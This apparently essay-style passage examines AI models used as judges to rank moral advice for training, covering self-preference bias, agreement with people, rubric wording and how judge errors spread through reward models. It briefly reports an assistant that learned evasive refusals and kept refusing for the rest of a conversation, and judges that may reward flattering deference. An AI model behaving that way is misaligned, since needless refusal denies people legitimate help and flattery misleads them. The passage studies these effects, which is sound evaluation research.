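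There is also a good case that checking is easier than producing. A mathematician can follow a proof that she could never have found. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compare a judge to a student, who should do at least as well on a multiple-choice exam as on one with written answers. An AI judge that would never have thought to ask what the father feared may still recognise it as a good question when it reads it. In one of the gymnastics experiments, human judges who could not perform the vault scored it as well as those who could.

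*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) provides some evidence of this in ethics. In that study, models wrote marking criteria for *MoReBench* cases, as philosophers had done. Even four small models covered 81 to 86% of the philosophers' criteria, although they had scored only 53 to 58% when they analysed the cases themselves. They could evidently identify more of what a good answer should contain than they included in their own answers. However, an AI judge decided what counted as covered, and listing considerations is easier than weighing them.

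Checking loses its advantage when both answers leave out the same thing. If neither includes a question about the father's fears, the judge has to come up with that question itself, as an adviser would. Even if it does, it can only choose one of the two answers.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models mark answers against criteria that a computer could verify, such as whether a program passes a test. For each judge they calculated:

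self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it wrongly passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A ratio of 1 means the judge is no more lenient with itself than with others. In the coding tests, most judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, but its mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own work. On a test of following simple instructions, only two judges clearly favoured themselves.

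Pombal and colleagues also examined conversations about health, which are closer to moral advice because the criteria include tone and communication as well as accuracy. There was no answer key, so they compared each judge with a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and a small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11. The bias was stronger for communication than for accuracy. Not every judge favoured itself, and the two Llama models if anything scored themselves more harshly. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found some self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers, including weak models whose answers almost never won.

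Some of this apparent favouritism may be uncertainty. A judge that answered a question wrongly may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will then sometimes pick its own. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, it is not favouring itself. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined were no longer statistically significant after this correction.

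The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Using a judge from another company should remove favouritism, but it will not help if the new judge also cannot identify the right answer. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

Researchers cannot run a program to show that an answer to an ethical question is wrong, so they cannot measure self-preference that way. When both answers come from the same model, as in *Constitutional AI*, the judge cannot favour one based on which model wrote it. It might still favour the answer closer to what it would have written, including one that matches its usual moral opinions. This bias would be hard to notice because every comparison would look fair.

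### Agreement with people about verdicts and reasons

Developers usually test an AI judge by checking how often it agrees with people. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) did this with 20 sets of human ratings and found that agreement varied widely, depending partly on how expert the raters were.

AI judges agree closely with people when the question is concrete. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge decided whether chatbots' replies broke particular rules of behaviour. The judge agreed with people 87% of the time, and people agreed with one another 89% of the time. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), the judge and people agreed well on whether a reply refused a request and whether it directed the user to outside help. They agreed much less on whether the reply was psychologically well grounded and relevant. But the two human raters barely agreed on these qualities either, with kappas of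 0.20 and 0.29, so the judge had no clear standard to meet.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's and AI judges' ratings of 300 single replies. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded a reply was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was, where 1 would be a perfect match. The low correlation for deference is worrying because too much deference to the user is close to flattery, and if judges do not detect it where people do, they could reward it without anyone noticing.

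An AI judge may reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short cases and, for most of them, to choose from a list of reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict as the majority of people in 88 to 89% of cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

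In one case, a driver's excuse for not paying cash at a toll booth is that he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people said the theft was irrelevant to the toll, but every model classified the excuse as morally wrong. When people gave a moral principle for their verdict on an excuse, they chose keeping promises most often, 27% of the time. The models chose it much less often and gave more weight to harm, respect and justice.

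This difference could matter a great deal to the daughter. A judge might agree with people that she should not simply ignore her promise, but only because her father would be upset. If he had forgotten the promise and would not be upset, that judge would no longer object. Someone who thinks the promise counts because he made plans relying on it might still object.

The people in the study did not agree much with one another about principles, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices for excuses overlapped by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.24 between people and models. The three leading models overlapped more with one another, at 0.48. A panel of judges from different companies might therefore share the same neglect of promises, even if it reduced self-preference.

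The study had only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, so it cannot show how models compare with people elsewhere. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested two judges on whether replies fitted documented cultural norms. The judges agreed with human annotators on about 86% of labels, and were usually stricter when they disagreed. But the test covered only norms that somebody had written down for the judge to read. The daughter's family may have an unwritten understanding about which child should decide, and the test does not show whether a judge would recognise it.

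No large study seems to have compared how AI judges and trained ethicists rank the same moral advice. When ethicists are involved, they usually write the grading criteria.

### Criteria that experts write

A developer can give the judge a list of points to check instead of asking which answer is better overall. This helps in other fields. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a detailed list raised the correlation between the judge's scores and those of human experts from 0.20 to 0.62, although the judge still overrated the models' work.

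In ethics, an AI judge's grades depend heavily on how the experts word their criteria. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs of criteria in which a philosopher and a model had made the same or nearly the same point. An AI judge checked the same answer against both versions in each pair. By its grading, answers met the philosophers' version 81% of the time and the models' version 89%. The philosophers had often added a condition, such as that something be "suitable and humane", or combined two requirements in one criterion.

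*MoReBench* had told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 public criteria against this instruction and propose new wording for those that didn't follow it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Rewording 44% of the criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 71% to 89%. The best and worst models' original scores had differed by only 12 points, so the wording affected the results more than the choice of model did.

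Zhu and Lazar conclude that the old scores made models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. That is plausible, but under the rewritten criteria Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90%. Perhaps they are equally good at this task, or the new criteria may be too easy to tell them apart. If a philosopher requires a solution to be humane as well as suitable, "humane" may be too much to add to one criterion, or it may be the most important part of the judgement. Since models proposed and reviewed the rewriting, we would need the philosophers' opinion of what it removed.

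### A model that learned from its own verdicts

A judge can agree with people about what makes a good moral argument and still fail to train a model that judges well. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma model. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and the ethics of care. It wrote eight answers each time, then compared every pair itself, in both orders, for the quality of the argument. A verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The model's preferences then became the reward in training.

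The researchers first checked the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. For about two thirds of the pairs, it gave the same verdict regardless of which argument came first. On those pairs, it chose the argument that people preferred 93% of the time when their preference was strong, but only 55% when it was weak. A larger Gemma model agreed with three experts on argument about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

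The table shows how training changed the model on tests it had not seen before.

| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options are in a different order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

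The model had become more consistent and much more direct, and it used words like "must" and "should" more often. But it was no better at resisting a one-sided story and slightly worse at understanding fables. If the daughter and her brother had each asked it about their quarrel, it would have been about as likely as before to side with each of them, and it would have done so more firmly.

This result comes from a single small model trained briefly on its own verdicts, and a stronger judge might produce better results. Still, a developer who had checked only how well this judge agreed with people would have expected an improvement.

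### Accuracy on the pairs that turn on lived experience

A similar problem can arise when a judge is good at most comparisons but bad at one kind. Take an invented example in which a fifth of the pairs turn on something that people learn mainly by living through it, such as what the first weeks after a move are like. Assume that experienced carers agree on which answer in each of these pairs is better. One judge is right on 90% of the ordinary pairs and 50% of the pairs that turn on experience. Its overall accuracy is:

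0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82

A second judge is just as good on the ordinary pairs but right on only 30% of the others:

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78

| In 1,000 pairs | Ordinary pairs | Pairs that turn on experience | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 720 right, 80 wrong | 100 right, 100 wrong | 82% |
| Second judge | 720 right, 80 wrong | 60 right, 140 wrong | 78% |

The judges' overall figures differ by only four points, but their effects on training are very different. The first judge's choices on the experience pairs cancel out, so the model learns nothing from them about what carers know. The second judge's choices teach it the opposite of what carers know. Under the preference formula, a reward model that matched the second judge's choices would score the worse answer about 0.85 points higher, since 1 ÷ (1 + exp(0.85)) is about 0.30.

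A judge does worse than a coin toss only if something regularly leads it to the wrong answer. If most written advice told families to visit every day at first, but many carers had found that this makes settling in harder for some parents, a judge that had learned from the advice would prefer the usual recommendation nearly every time. Nobody has measured how AI judges do on such pairs, so the 30% is only an illustration. But *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes the general point that evaluation can become biased when a judge's accuracy varies across parts of a test.

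An ordinary test could easily miss the problem. With 200 test pairs, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about three points, so 78% is hard to distinguish from 82%. If the developer separately scores the 40 pairs that depend on experience, chance moves the result by seven or eight points, but the two judges are 20 points apart. The developer would probably have to ask carers which pairs those are.

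### One judge and many families

If a human adviser wrongly tells the daughter to visit her father every day, she may object that he gets agitated when she leaves, and the adviser can reconsider the advice. The next family will probably see a different adviser, who makes different mistakes.

An AI judge's mistake spreads further. The reward model learns a general pattern from the judge's choices and applies it to answers the judge never saw. Training then favours answers that score well, which can exaggerate the mistake, as when the assistant in *Constitutional AI* began telling people they were valued. The finished model gives similar answers to everyone who asks a similar question. The daughter cannot object to the judge's choice because she never sees the answer it rejected.

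Training causes this, and it can spread human judges' mistakes in the same way. In Anthropic's work before *Constitutional AI*, the people who compared answers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant learned to say that it couldn't answer, and sometimes kept doing so for the rest of the conversation. But those comparisons came from many people, whose individual quirks partly cancelled out, whereas a single AI judge has the same quirks in every comparison.

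An AI judge is also easier to correct than a profession of human advisers, provided someone discovers its mistakes. If a developer finds that its judge undervalues promises, it can change the instructions, run the comparisons again and retrain the graded model for all its users. Changing the habits of a thousand human advisers would take years.

### What people could add

Having people review an AI judge's verdicts often works badly as a safeguard. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes how reviewers become anchored to the model's verdict or simply approve it. It recommends that experts identify the information that matters and leave the laborious checking to the model.

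For the care-home answers, people who have moved a parent could list, before seeing any verdict, what a good answer should mention or ask. The judge would then check each answer against their list. This draws on Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges do much better when someone else supplies information they lack. The same people should also compare some pairs of answers without the list, so that the developer can see where their choices differ from the judge's. If they often prefer answers that score badly on their own list, the list is missing something they know.

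Carers can also be wrong, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies. Since people tend to defend the choice they made, the developer needs some carers who moved a parent and some who decided against it. It should also ask families some months later how the advice turned out, because raters cannot learn this by comparing two texts.

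Residents may also value different things from the daughters and sons who would do most of this rating. A father might care more about keeping his dog than about how often his family visits. Unless developers ask residents, or people who spend their days with them, the judge will be trained on what families think makes a good answer, with no data on what families overlook.
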